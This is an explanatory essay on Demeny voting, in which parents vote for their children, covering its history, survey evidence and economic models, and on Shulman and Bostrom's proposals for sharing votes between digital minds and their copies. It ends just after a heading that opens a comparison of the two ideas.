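# Demeny Voting and the Political Representation of Digital Minds

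## Paul Demeny's proposal that parents vote for their children

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests that matter for its own sake, whether it is an AI system or an emulated human brain. If politics should respect those interests, the digital mind might vote for itself, or its creator might vote for it. The creator is whoever develops a digital mind or causes a particular instance of it to exist, such as a company, a user, or a person who duplicates themselves. Duplicating an existing mind produces a copy, a digital mind that may then diverge from the original. A creator who voted for a digital mind would be its proxy, a person who casts a vote that belongs to someone else.

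The nearest existing proposal is Demeny voting, under which parents or guardians cast votes on behalf of children too young to vote, so a family's voting power grows with each child. It is named after Paul Demeny, a demographer at the Population Council in New York, who suggested it in 1986. The idea is older, and the French and German parliaments have both debated versions of it.

### What Demeny proposed

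Demeny made this proposal in *Pronatalist Policies in Low-Fertility Countries* (1986), a paper about government attempts to raise fertility. Couples decide for themselves how many children to have, and in much of the rich world those decisions had begun to shrink the population. By the start of this century, European women were having 1.4 children on average. Demeny calculated in *Population Policy and the Demographic Transition* (2011) that a country that stayed at that level would lose about a third of its population each generation.

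Low fertility also makes the electorate older. Older voters have fewer years ahead of them, and Demeny thought that legislatures would favour their interests over those of the young, even allowing for a good deal of altruism. *Long-Term Economic Implications of Demeny Voting* (Bonatti and Lorenzetti, 2022) describes a possible vicious circle: fewer births give older people more political weight, policy then favours them over young families, and young families have fewer children.

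In his 1986 paper, Demeny wrote that children should not go without a vote for some 18 years. He proposed to "let custodial parents exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age" in order to "make the political system more responsive to the young generation's interests". In this wording, the voting right belongs to the child from the start, and the parent only exercises it until the child grows up. *Give Parents the Vote* (Kleinfeld and Sachs 2025), the newest full defence of the idea, cites the passage at page 354.

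Looking back in 2011, Demeny said that the voting reform was meant to make parliament more receptive to population policies and was not strictly one itself. He listed three such policies alongside it. The state could pay a parent raising three, four or five children the full-time wage that the parent's qualifications would earn elsewhere. It could give people who had raised many children much better treatment in public pensions and health care. It could also introduce compulsory civilian service for young adults and exempt those who became parents. So Demeny expected the extra votes to affect the number of births by changing the laws. He saw the votes as symbolic recognition of parents, but he did not offer them as an inducement to have a child.

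Several things now associated with the proposal came later. The economist Warren Sanderson coined the name "Demeny voting" in 2007. Demeny's suggestion that mothers might vote for their daughters and fathers for their sons appears in the 2011 article. The version now usual, in which each parent casts half a vote for each child, is also a later addition. Wolf, Goldschmidt and Petersen (2015), in *Votes on behalf of children*, arrived at it by ruling out three alternatives whose problems it avoids. If the parents had to agree on one ballot, each would have to reveal their choice to the other, which breaks the secrecy of the vote. If the mother voted for the first child, the father for the second and so on, one parent would get an extra vote in any family with an odd number of children. Taking turns from one election to the next seemed too complicated.

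Take two parents with two children. Each parent has one vote of their own and half a vote for each child:

1 + ½ + ½ = 2

Under Demeny's proposal, a household of two parents and two children would cast four votes, two per parent, instead of the two it casts today. In general, p parents with c children would cast p + c votes, or 1 + c/p each, so a single parent with two children would cast three. Demeny's 2011 variant keeps the household total the same but can divide it unequally. If both children in the two-parent household are girls, the mother casts three votes and the father one.

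Each new child adds one vote to the national total, however the parents divide the votes. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have suggested that people who copy themselves share a single vote with their copies, so that copying would not increase the total.

### Two reasons for the rule

Advocates of Demeny voting argue that society owes children representation and that the rule would lead to better policy. These are quite different reasons, but advocates often conflate them.

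Wolf and colleagues rely mostly on the first. They start from "one person, one vote", the principle that each member of the electorate has a single vote of equal weight. They argue that everyone affected by political decisions should have a chance of altering the result, whether or not they ever do. Leaving decisions to other voters works only if everybody wants the same things or voters are altruistic enough, and neither is a safe assumption in a large and varied society. Children are citizens, and the laws affect them. A small child cannot use a vote or sell a house, but can own a house while a parent handles the sale. In the same way, a child could hold the right to vote while a parent exercised it.

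Whose vote it is matters a great deal to this argument. Wolf and colleagues borrow from the German legal scholar Franz Reimer a distinction between two schemes that could give the same people the same number of ballots. In an original parents' vote, parents receive additional votes of their own, in proportion to the number of their children. Wolf and colleagues reject this as a privilege for one group of citizens. They accept a derived parents' vote, in which the vote belongs to the child and the parent casts it.

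The better-policy argument is closer to Demeny's own. In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (1998), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs assumed for the sake of discussion that older voters might use their power too much for their own short-term benefit, and asked which institutions could correct for it. Karl Hinrichs of the University of Bremen gave German figures in *Voto ai minori e parità intergenerazionale*, the Italian version of his paper *Do the old exploit the young?* (2002). From 1973 to 1998, the share of Germans under 18 living on social assistance rose from 1.9 to 6.8 per cent, while the share among the elderly fell from 2.8 to 1.3 per cent. Hinrichs did not attribute all of this to voting power, since long-term unemployment and a growing number of single-parent families contributed a lot to the rise in child poverty.

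Bonatti and Lorenzetti turned the better-policy argument into a mathematical model. The government in their model taxes workers and the retired and pays young adults a subsidy for each child. It weights each generation according to its voting strength, so young adults gain weight when parents receive their children's votes. In the long run, population growth, output per adult, the consumption of young adults and the well-being a person can expect at birth all rise.

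However, the gains in this model do not depend on parents voting with their children's interests in mind. The young adults in the model care about their own consumption, now and in old age, and about how many children they have, but not about how well those children fare. A country could therefore adopt Demeny voting, get everything the model predicts, and still have no one representing its children.

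Parents might also vote conscientiously for their children and ask for more nurseries, which the government then pays for with debt. Demeny voting would then succeed if its aim was to represent children, but fail if its aim was to stop pushing costs into the future.

Testing the better-policy argument means looking at outcomes such as child poverty, public debt and births, while testing the representation argument means looking at how parents decide. Wolf and colleagues say that if parents would merely multiply a choice they had made in their own interest, the reform would breach "one person, one vote" and legislators should reject it. To find out whether parents would do this, they planned a survey after a German election. It would ask parents how they had voted, how much various policies mattered to them and to their eldest child, and how they would cast half a vote for each child. They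 included the policy questions because casting the same vote for a child wouldn't show that a parent had ignored the child's interests. A parent might choose a party for its foreign policy and then sincerely choose it again on the child's behalf for its policy on schools.

Wolf and colleagues had little evidence to go on in 2015. A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank, had found that parents were more short-term in outlook than childless people, apparently because daily problems weighed on them more. As counterevidence, Wolf and colleagues cite Ebonya Washington's 2008 finding that fathers of daughters vote further to the left, which they take as a sign that parents do consider their children's interests. But Washington studied how fathers who were legislators voted on women's issues, which is quite different from how ordinary parents might use an extra half vote.

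Hinrichs thought the case failed, because nobody could presume that the wider franchise would lead to the hoped-for policies, and he found no strong argument from principle either.

### Objections and replies

Some opponents, Hinrichs reported, hold that nobody can vote for anyone else because voting, like marrying or making a will, requires an informed decision that no one can make for a person who is unable to make it. The political scientist Olsson (2008) replies in *Children's Suffrage* that parents already choose where a child lives, what it eats and which school it goes to, look after its property and represent it in court. Many of these decisions matter far more to the child than the choice of a candidate, so Olsson finds it absurd to trust parents with all of them but refuse them the child's vote for fear of abuse.

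He also argues that a three-year-old who votes through a parent would be a better-informed voter than an 18-year-old. Most parents of young children are over 30, and political knowledge rises with age. In Swedish surveys between 1985 and 2002, 7 per cent of first-time voters scored well on political knowledge, compared with 35 per cent of the oldest.

Olsson's list does not fully answer the objection. Parents cannot marry on a child's behalf or write the child's will, and someone who thinks voting belongs with these acts can accept everything on the list. In *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, the law professor Fishkin (2025) argues that voting also differs from the decisions parents do make. The law lets parents decide about a child's operation or savings because they know the child best and the decision mainly concerns that child. A vote helps choose a government for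 everybody, and knowing one's own child gives one no special claim to decide for the whole community. Every citizen, parent or not, has a duty to vote for what seems best for all, including children.

Kleinfeld and Sachs instead assume that at least one purpose of voting is to protect people's interests in proportion to their numbers. Much of the dispute depends on this assumption. If a vote is a means of protection, a baby needs one as much as anybody. Someone who sees a vote as a judgement about the common good can object that a baby has no judgement to contribute and its parents have already given theirs.

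Olsson concedes that children can neither choose nor dismiss their parents. He replies that elected politicians also break promises and serve their own interests, yet people still accept representation. But voters can remove a bad politician, while a child with a bad proxy has to wait until they are old enough to vote. This is one reason the law professor Jane Rutherford drew up criteria in 1998 for who should hold a child's vote.

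The more familiar complaint is that parents would have more votes than other people. Sweden once gave more votes to people who paid more tax, and John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for university graduates. Defenders answer that the extra votes belong to the children. In Olsson's terms, parents would have these votes at their disposal without owning them. Kleinfeld and Sachs say that their proposal is about "extra people" rather than extra votes, and they add that the present system is not neutral. American states count children when they draw electoral districts. In a district with many children, fewer adults share the choice of a representative, so each adult's vote counts for more, and adults in effect already vote for children who are not their own.

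Fishkin accepts that this sets Kleinfeld and Sachs apart from J.D. Vance, who argued before he became vice president that parents deserve more power because they have a greater stake in the country. Vance's argument is about the merits of parents, so saying that the votes are really the children's doesn't support it. Fishkin still insists that parents and non-parents should each have one vote.

The defenders' answer is correct as a description of the law, but whether it describes what would happen in the polling booth depends on the parents. Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults The Vote*, points out that American parents are on average considerably more conservative than their children, so their proxy votes would often go against what the children want. He would give the children's share of the vote to young adults, whose politics are closer to the children's. Kleinfeld and Sachs,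 in a reply to their critics, explain that in an average district this would multiply the vote of everyone aged 18 to 29 by 1.7. Fishkin would lower the voting age to 14 instead, which still leaves out everyone younger. The objection from political differences is strongest for teenagers, who have political opinions that a parent's vote could contradict. It is weaker for babies, who have interests but no opinions, because a conservative parent may judge those interests as well as anyone.

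In 1986, the political theorist Jon Elster raised a problem for anyone who defends such a reform by its results. If older voters would block a rise in the pension age, they would also block votes for parents, because they can see where those votes would lead. A reformer who could overcome their opposition to the new voting rule could have raised the pension age directly. Demeny granted in 2011 that the objection was "no doubt valid". He still thought the proposal worth making to draw attention to the imbalance between generations, a much smaller aim than changing the law.

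Elster's argument is a weaker objection to the claim that society owes children representation. Demeny's proposal may still be likely to fail, but the argument gives no reason to think the claim is mistaken. Voters do sometimes give up power when they come to believe they hold it unfairly; for example, legislatures elected only by men gave women the vote.

John Wall, a professor of childhood studies, proposed a variant in 2014 for children who have views of their own. An adult proxy votes for the child at first, but the child may claim the vote at any age and cast it personally. This would resolve a case that worries Olsson, in which a 15-year-old has firm convictions that conflict with her parents'. It changes nothing for infants, and some teenagers would probably find it awkward to ask their parents for the vote back.

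## What happened when countries considered votes for parents

Demeny voting has long been proposed but never put into practice. The French and German parliaments debated several versions and adopted none, and Bonatti and Lorenzetti wrote in 2023 that no country gives the parents of minor children more electoral weight than other adults. The evidence on how the rule would work therefore comes from surveys, most of them Japanese, and from economic models.

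### France and Germany

France gave all men over 21 the vote in 1848, and the idea of family voting soon followed. *Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (Jäger, 2018) begins the idea's history with the poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine, who predicted in 1850 that a father would one day have as many votes as there were old men, women and children in his home. About twenty years later, Jacques de Jouvenel put the first family voting bill before the National Assembly. The bill, which would have given a man extra votes for his wife, minor children and adult daughters, failed to win a majority. None of these early supporters wanted women to vote. They hoped that giving fathers their families' votes would end the run of revolutions and keep politics conservative.

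In 1923, Henri Roulleaux-Dugage proposed the French bill closest to Demeny's idea. It would have given every citizen a vote, regardless of sex or age, with fathers casting the votes of their children under 21. The deputies debated it passionately, but the early dissolution of parliament stopped them from deciding.

The Vichy regime, which ruled France under German occupation, came nearer to adopting a family vote. Its draft constitution of December 1943 promised a second vote to the father, or in some cases the mother, of three or more children under 21. This rewarded large families more than it represented children, since a father of six would have had the same two votes as a father of three. The proposal never became law. The main Resistance organisation had also campaigned for a family vote, but individual voting prevailed in 1944, when Charles de Gaulle's provisional government gave women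 the vote on the same terms as men.

In Germany, members of several parties introduced motions for parental proxy voting in 2003 and 2008, and the Bundestag rejected both. The main legal obstacle is the constitution, which requires equal elections and sets the voting age at 18. Most German legal scholars think the age limit determines who holds the right to vote as well as who may use it, so children would have no vote for their parents to cast. Parliament can amend the age limit, but the constitution also forbids any change to the principle of democracy, and opponents argue that equal voting is part of that principle.

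The Bundestag's research service summarised the dispute in 2017. Supporters said the law would have to keep the parent's vote and the child's separate in practice. A child might, for example, sue its parents to make them vote for a particular party. This safeguard would not help a baby, and a child able to bring such a case could probably vote without a proxy. Opponents called the scheme disguised plural voting and compared it with the old Prussian franchise, which gave more weight to people who paid more tax.

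### Hungary, Japan and North America

In March 2011 the Fidesz government in Hungary published a draft constitution that gave an extra vote to women with a child. Demeny heard about it on the morning of a discussion in Japan, later published as *Demeny Voting and Its Impact* (Demeny, Aoki and colleagues 2011). He believed this was the first official proposal to put the idea in a constitution, but the Vichy draft had included it 67 years earlier. Demeny mentioned that Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, had suggested something similar. Another participant, the businessman Jiro Ushio, remarked that such ideas had often been associated with authoritarian regimes. In April 2011 Fidesz admitted that its proposal would probably not take effect for some time, and it never has.

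Economists led the discussion in Japan. Aoki and Vaithianathan (2010), in *Political Economy of Low Fertility and Changing Population Age Structure*, argued that Japanese governments had worried about low fertility since the 1980s but had done little for families, because parents were a small and shrinking group of voters. None of the top issues in the Liberal Democratic Party's manifestos for 2003, 2005 and 2007 was child or family policy, and two of the three manifestos led with pensions. From the 2005 census, they estimated how Demeny voting would change the balance:

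| Group | Share of votes without the rule | Share with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of children under 18 | 24% | 37% |
| People over 55 | 43% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 33% | 28% |

The parents' 37 per cent includes the votes they would cast for their children. Parents would go from little more than half the voting strength of the over-55s to a slight lead over them. However, the estimate counts everyone entitled to vote, and older people vote more often. *Intergenerational Voter Preference Survey* (Aoki and Vaithianathan, 2012) reports that turnout in the 2009 election was 85 per cent among people aged 65 to 69 and 47 per cent among those aged 20 to 24. The over-55s would therefore probably cast more than 35 per cent of the ballots.

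In *How to give children the vote* (2012), Corak proposed that Canada give a child's whole vote to the mother, as it already did with money meant for children. In the United States, the recent debate is mostly between law professors. Stephanopoulos agrees with Kleinfeld and Sachs that excluding children distorts public policy, but rejects their remedy.

### Would parents vote differently for a child?

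Aoki and Vaithianathan asked Japanese parents this question in an online survey on 27 and 28 December 2011. Just over 2,000 adults took part, and 1,027 of them had a child under 20, then the voting age. About half of the others had only adult children, and the rest had no children.

The 1,027 parents in the survey chose the most important of 11 policy areas, and then the most important one for their youngest child. Only 8 per cent put education first in their own answer, but 30 per cent put it first for the child. The share choosing pensions fell from 15 to 4 per cent. So these parents saw that a child's interests might differ from their own.

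Their choice of party changed much less. The Liberal Democrats would have received 19 per cent of the parents' own votes and 16 per cent of the children's, and Your Party, a smaller party, 12 and 15 per cent. About 40 per cent of parents chose no party for themselves, and nearly as many chose none for the child. The differences between the two sets of totals show that at least 66 of the 1,027 parents, or 6 per cent, answered differently for the child. The true number was higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. A quarter of the parents who chose the Democratic Party for themselves chose another party for the child, yet that party's two totals were almost the same.

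Even a parent who splits the two votes may not be thinking of the child. Among the named parties, Your Party gained the most from the children's votes, but voters did not associate it with education. When the survey also offered parents a vote for the child, the share who supported no party in their own answers fell from 61 per cent to 40 per cent. Aoki and Vaithianathan suspect that some parents used the two votes together to get closer to their own ideal mix of policies.

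They also write that parents who cared most about education were more likely to split their votes, but their regression shows no such effect. The regression also includes 1,544 people, although only 1,027 were asked how they would vote for a child.

Survey answers can show that parents recognise a difference between their interests and their child's, but they are much weaker evidence of how parents would vote. Respondents answered consecutive questions about the child's party and the parent's party, which may have encouraged them to give two different answers, and their answers had no consequences. The participants were also unrepresentative of voters. Of those who named a party they had backed in 2009, 60 per cent named the Democratic Party, compared with 42 per cent of actual voters.

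Demeny voting would probably change what the parties offer, too. Aoki and Vaithianathan think the parties looked so alike to parents because they were all courting older voters, and they expect manifestos to change first under Demeny voting. If they are right, a survey about the existing parties would underestimate how often parents would split their votes.

### Who would accept the rule

*Support for Franchise Extension for Children* (Vaithianathan, Aoki and Sbai, 2013) used the same survey to study opposition to Demeny voting. Thirty-two per cent of parents with a child under 20 opposed it, compared with 56 per cent of people without children and 68 per cent of parents whose children had all grown up.

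These groups differ in many ways besides the votes they would gain, so Vaithianathan and colleagues compared parents by the age of their youngest child. A parent whose youngest is 19 would get an extra vote, while a parent whose youngest is 20 would not, and the two are otherwise likely to be similar. They estimated the probability that a parent opposes the rule as:

0.292 + 0.0031 × (age of youngest child) + 0.300 if that child is 20 or older

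They report that losing voting power doubles opposition, from 29 to 59 per cent. Those figures leave out the equation's middle term. With it included, opposition at age 20 rises from about 35 to 65 per cent, which is still a jump of 30 percentage points. People who prioritised education or child support were about 9 points less likely to oppose the rule, but the evidence for this effect is weaker.

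This roughly fits Elster's objection, which predicts that people who would lose power under the reform will tend to oppose it. Aoki, Sbai and Vaithianathan later presented the survey in *Voluntary Extension of Franchise*, which concluded that it would be difficult to introduce Demeny voting with the consent of existing voters.

Support also depends heavily on how the question is asked. For *Preferences of Voters and Young People for Political Parties, Policies, Demeny Voting*, Aoki, Uwasu and Saijo (2013) surveyed 3,090 people two days before the December 2012 general election. They found that 36 per cent of parents with underage children accepted the rule, compared with 68 per cent a year earlier. So many parents are unlikely to have changed their minds. The 2011 survey offered five ways of allocating the child's vote and one way to oppose the idea, and the researchers counted anyone who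 picked an allocation as a supporter. The 2012 results have one category for accepting the rule and five for reasons to reject it.

Acceptance in 2012 was highest, at 45 per cent, among 16- and 17-year-olds, whose parents would cast their votes. A smaller share of parents accepted the idea.

### What the economic models predict

In Bonatti and Lorenzetti's model, where the government weights the two adult generations by their voting strength, the weight on young adults is:

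(young adults + φ × children) / (young adults + φ × children + retired)

Here φ is the number of votes that parents receive for each child. It is 0 today and would be 1 under full Demeny voting. If the three generations are the same size, young adults have a weight of 1/2 today and 2/3 under full Demeny voting. The government then taxes retirees' capital income more heavily, which leaves young adults better off. They spend some of the gain on having more children and save some of it, and the added capital raises output.

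Young adults have more children because they are richer, not because of a larger subsidy per child, which does not depend on φ in the solution. The model has no education spending. All young adults in it are alike, so it cannot represent a conflict between parents and childless people of the same age.

Lifetime well-being rises in the long run. The effect on consumption in old age is unclear, because retired people own more capital but pay more tax on it. People who are already old when the reform takes effect lose from the change in taxes and die before the benefits appear.

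Boffa, Reggiani and colleagues (2022), in *Enfranchising children through proxy voting*, instead model a conflict between parents and non-parents. Public money can go to something everyone enjoys immediately or to education, which benefits society over time. In their probabilistic voting model, parties are unsure how any individual will vote, so they try to please the groups that could bring them the most votes. Giving parents more votes in this model increases spending on education and leads people to have more children.

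In a later version, *Changing demography by changing democracy*, Boffa, Reggiani and colleagues (2026) describe the extra votes as a commitment device. Aoki and Vaithianathan had made the same argument for Japan. A child needs support for many years, but a couple has little reason to rely on a policy that the next government may cancel. A lasting change in who holds the votes makes the policy harder to cancel. Boffa and colleagues find that non-parents can also gain in the long run, but only under some conditions.

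Grechyna and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Fertility and Welfare Under Demeny Voting*, focus on the trade-off between spending taxes on child-rearing and spending them on pensions. Each government chooses its policy based on the current state of the economy and is not bound by earlier promises. Grechyna and Vaithianathan find that the voting rule with the greatest benefit across demographic groups depends on the fertility rate.

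The models therefore disagree most about welfare. Bonatti and Lorenzetti predict a long-run gain in lifetime well-being for all parameter values that give a stable economy. Their model includes no childless people, so a country could not use this result to reassure its childless citizens. In the other two models, the benefits are conditional, either for non-parents or from the choice of voting rule.

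### Would people have more children?

Bonatti and Lorenzetti predict that votes for parents would lead to more births, as do Boffa and colleagues. In both models, the votes have this effect by changing government policy. Nobody in Bonatti and Lorenzetti's model has a child in order to gain a vote.

Few people in the Japanese surveys worried about parents having children for votes. In 2011 only 6 of the 965 opponents gave this as their main reason, and in 2012 only 1 per cent of everyone surveyed did. The cost of raising a child makes it unlikely, although the surveys don't prove that it would never happen. In 2002 the Japanese government estimated that cost at 832,000 yen a year, and in return the parents would get one vote among tens of millions. The incentive could be much stronger with digital minds if they are cheap to create.

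The effect through policy could be substantial. Aoki and Vaithianathan cite a comparison of rich countries by Feyrer, Sacerdote and Stern, in which an extra 1 per cent of GDP spent on children went with 0.12 more children per woman. Japan was spending 0.75 per cent of GDP on families and Sweden 3.54 per cent. If Demeny voting had pushed Japan all the way to the Swedish level, and if the relationship is causal, the gain would have been:

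0.12 × (3.54 − 0.75) ≈ 0.33 children per woman

Japan's fertility rate was 1.26 in 2005, so it would have risen to about 1.6. That is a large increase, but a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration.

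## Shulman and Bostrom on copies and shared votes

Copying a digital mind could be a much cheaper way to gain a vote than raising a child. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered how this would affect political equality. The published version (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) is a chapter in *Rethinking Moral Status*. They do not mention Demeny in the 2020 draft, and their suggestion works in the opposite direction from Demeny voting, since people who copied themselves would give up part of their own vote.

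### From copying to political control

The paper is mainly about how much well-being digital minds could get from a given amount of resources. Only a few sentences are about voting, but they contain a complete argument.

Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. As long as digital minds earn enough to pay for more hardware, their numbers could grow exponentially until they reach some other limit. Population growth that would take humans centuries might take a fraction of a human lifetime. A copy also starts as a fully developed mind, so making it wait 18 years to vote, as a newborn does, would be hard to justify.

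Shulman and Bostrom think that three widely accepted principles conflict once some citizens can multiply this fast. These are an equal vote for everyone, equal access to state support and the freedom to reproduce. If digital minds had the same claim to a basic income as humans, the money would soon run out, or the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. And if digital minds made up an enormous majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and property rights, so humans could lose their income and savings through a fair election.

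The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* disputes the paper's argument about income. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this discrimination, so a government could likewise pay humans more than digital minds because humans cost more to keep alive. That seems right, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to voting, because democracies don't give extra votes to people with greater needs.

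A more serious gap in the argument is that a majority has control only if its members vote together. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and these minds might disagree about taxes as much as humans do. The argument is strongest for copies of a single mind, which would start with the same opinions.

How soon this could matter is very uncertain. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that someone would create such a mind by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per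 cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad then asked the respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. In the median forecast, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a million humans after two years and of a billion humans after five. Some respondents expected much slower growth, so the mean for a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

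These forecasts are only loosely related to the number of possible voters. Welfare capacity measures how much a mind can benefit or suffer, so one enormous mind could have much of the total and still be a single voter. Caviola and Saad left open how to count digital minds because they struggled to find a suitable criterion. An electoral register would need such a criterion. They also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

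### Would we accept the rule for humans?

One response is to defend a special privilege for humans. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and they ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose instead to test a restriction by asking whether we could endorse it for humans who could do the same thing.

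Shulman and Bostrom pair the test with two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true of such beings if they differ only in how they came into existence.

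*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still hold that no digital mind has any interests. The principles rule out certain reasons for refusing political rights to a mind that is relevantly like ours, but they can't show that a particular AI system should have those rights.

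To apply the test, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Some would produce enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring prospective parents to put up money for the child's needs in advance, or by issuing permits under a quota.

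Shulman and Bostrom then imagine humans who can make any number of exact duplicates of themselves. Whoever was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones" could decide elections, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that countries would change their constitutions to prevent this. For example, they suggest that the creator "might have to share their own voting power with the copies they create". They conclude that if such changes would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

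The argument is weakest where it infers what societies could justify from what they would do. Human majorities have accepted many unjust restrictions, as Shulman and Bostrom stress when they discuss privileges for humans. Everyone who voted to adopt the shared vote would have a whole vote, and the copies who would get only a fraction of one would not exist yet.

Consent is a reasonable defense of vote sharing when people duplicate themselves. If a woman decides to make a copy and knows that the two will share her vote, both will remember agreeing to it. This defense doesn't cover an AI system that a company builds from scratch, because the system could not have agreed before it existed and the company has no vote to share with it.

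### How to divide a vote

Shulman and Bostrom offer the shared vote as one possible adjustment and give no formula. The simplest version is equal division. If a person with one vote makes n copies, n + 1 people share the vote, and each of them has:

1 / (n + 1)

If a person has one copy, each of them has half a vote, and if the person has 99 copies, each has a hundredth. The shares always add up to one vote, so a rich person could not gain influence by paying for more copies.

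A shared vote also resolves a case from the blog post *How robots and monsters might break* (2015), in which a being splits into a million individuals, claims a vote for each and later merges back into one. The being would have one vote the whole time.

Equal division has a drawback when someone makes copies at different times. Suppose Anna copies herself once, so that she and the copy have half a vote each, and later makes nine more copies. Equal division among all 11 would cut the first copy's share from 1/2 to 1/11 because of a decision Anna alone made. Alternatively, Anna could split only her own remaining share each time she makes a copy. The first copy would then keep its half, while Anna would have 1/1,024 of a vote after making ten copies. This is closer to Shulman and Bostrom's wording, in which creators share their *own* voting power, and it makes the person who decides to copy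 bear more of the loss. But it gives the copies very unequal shares based only on the order in which she made them.

Whether a shared vote is compatible with "one person, one vote" depends on whether a copy is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom mention in a footnote that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same person. If it is the same person, that person is entitled to only one vote. If it is a new person, sharing a vote gives some people less than a full vote. It may make sense to call Anna and her copy the same person in the first minute after copying, but this is much less plausible after 20 years of separate lives.

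### An earlier proposal on LessWrong

The idea of dividing votes is older than the paper. In 2013, someone at the Future of Humanity Institute started a discussion called *Ideas wanted* on the forum LessWrong. It was about democracy among "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's word for human minds emulated in software. One commenter proposed that everyone should keep their current vote, but that anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", should divide their voting power with it. The commenter reasoned that if copies start out with the original's opinions, the political balance will shift only when somebody changes their mind. If "flesh" copies were meant to include ordinary children, parents would lose part of their vote with each birth, whereas Demeny voting would give them extra votes to cast on their children's behalf.

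Another commenter would have let copies vote only after they had had time to diverge from the original. Someone objected, apparently to this suggestion, that ems could be designed never to diverge and that evolutionary pressure would favour such designs. This is a serious problem for a waiting period, because a million such copies could wait and then cast a million identical votes. It is a much smaller problem for the shared vote, since the million copies would still have one vote between them. The shared vote is harder to defend when copies do diverge, because people with different lives and opinions then have to split a single vote.

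A commenter raised a further objection, that the shares would be too small, to a harsher proposal under which anyone who made an illegal clone would forfeit all their own rights to the clone. If someone made 100 clones before anyone stopped them, each clone would get a hundredth of the creator's property, vote and guaranteed standard of living, which might be too little to survive on.

Having a hundredth of an income is a more urgent problem than having a hundredth of a vote, since even a whole vote rarely decides an election. But the 100 clones would share one vote, so a party would gain no more from helping all of them than from helping one other voter. If votes are meant to protect people in proportion to their numbers, as Kleinfeld and Sachs assume, the main drawback of the shared vote is that it would leave copies with very little protection.

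Some participants doubted that votes should depend on the number of minds. One asked whether an em running at ten times normal speed should get ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would feel like 40 years to it. Another replied that this would give more power to the rich, who could pay for more speed. A third suggested replacing elected leaders with a composite mind built from memories that everyone contributed. Copies would add little to it, because most of their memories would be the same.

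### Changing the vote or limiting the copies

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state the choice more firmly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They write that "one person, one vote" cannot continue unchanged once it is possible to make huge numbers of minds that are sure to back a chosen cause. Either the voting rule has to change, or the law has to control who makes such minds. The document, marked as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* in 2025, is a list of tentative claims, none of which they officially endorse.

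A shared vote only works if the law can tell who is a copy of whom. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *Strange Intelligence* that there is a continuum between duplicating a mind and creating a new one. In an excerpt posted as *New in Draft*, he notes that a creator could introduce random or deliberate variation into each duplicate. Anyone trying to win an election could therefore make a million minds that differed just enough to count as new people but still voted the same way.

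Limiting the number of new minds avoids this problem, but the limits might have to be very strict. Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. Even with a seven-year waiting period, typical for immigrants applying for citizenship, the duplicates could cause political chaos after a few election cycles. If each AI person could duplicate only once a year, the population could still double every year and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel considers imposing humanlike costs and delays on AI reproduction, though he grants this might seem needlessly restrictive to the AI persons.

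Any limit on copying also raises the question of how to treat illegal copies. A LessWrong commenter thought they would either have no rights and form a huge disenfranchised majority, or have full rights and give the government a strong reason to hunt them down. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a compromise in which copies from illegal mass-replication might have less political power than otherwise similar minds. This would reduce both the incentive to make them and their effect on elections.

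That may look like a breach of the ontogeny principle, since the copies would have less power because of how they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman answer that the principle is about moral status, and that beings with the same status can still be treated differently for overriding practical reasons. This makes their position consistent, but it considerably weakens the protection the principle offers. An illegal copy would lose political power to deter someone else, even though the copy did nothing wrong.

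Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related AI instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, such as intellectual property or a reputation. They compare this to holding people responsible for what their younger selves did. They do not extend the idea to voting, but a group of copies could likewise share a single vote and decide together how to cast it.

At the end of the document, Shulman and Bostrom recommend that at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. They thought in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation. The role could be part-time at first, with more resources and independence later. The representative would speak for digital minds without casting votes for them, and would work for the company that created them.

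## Whether a creator could vote for a digital mind as a parent would for a child

Nobody appears to have applied Demeny voting to digital minds by name, so any comparison is an inference from two separate literatures.

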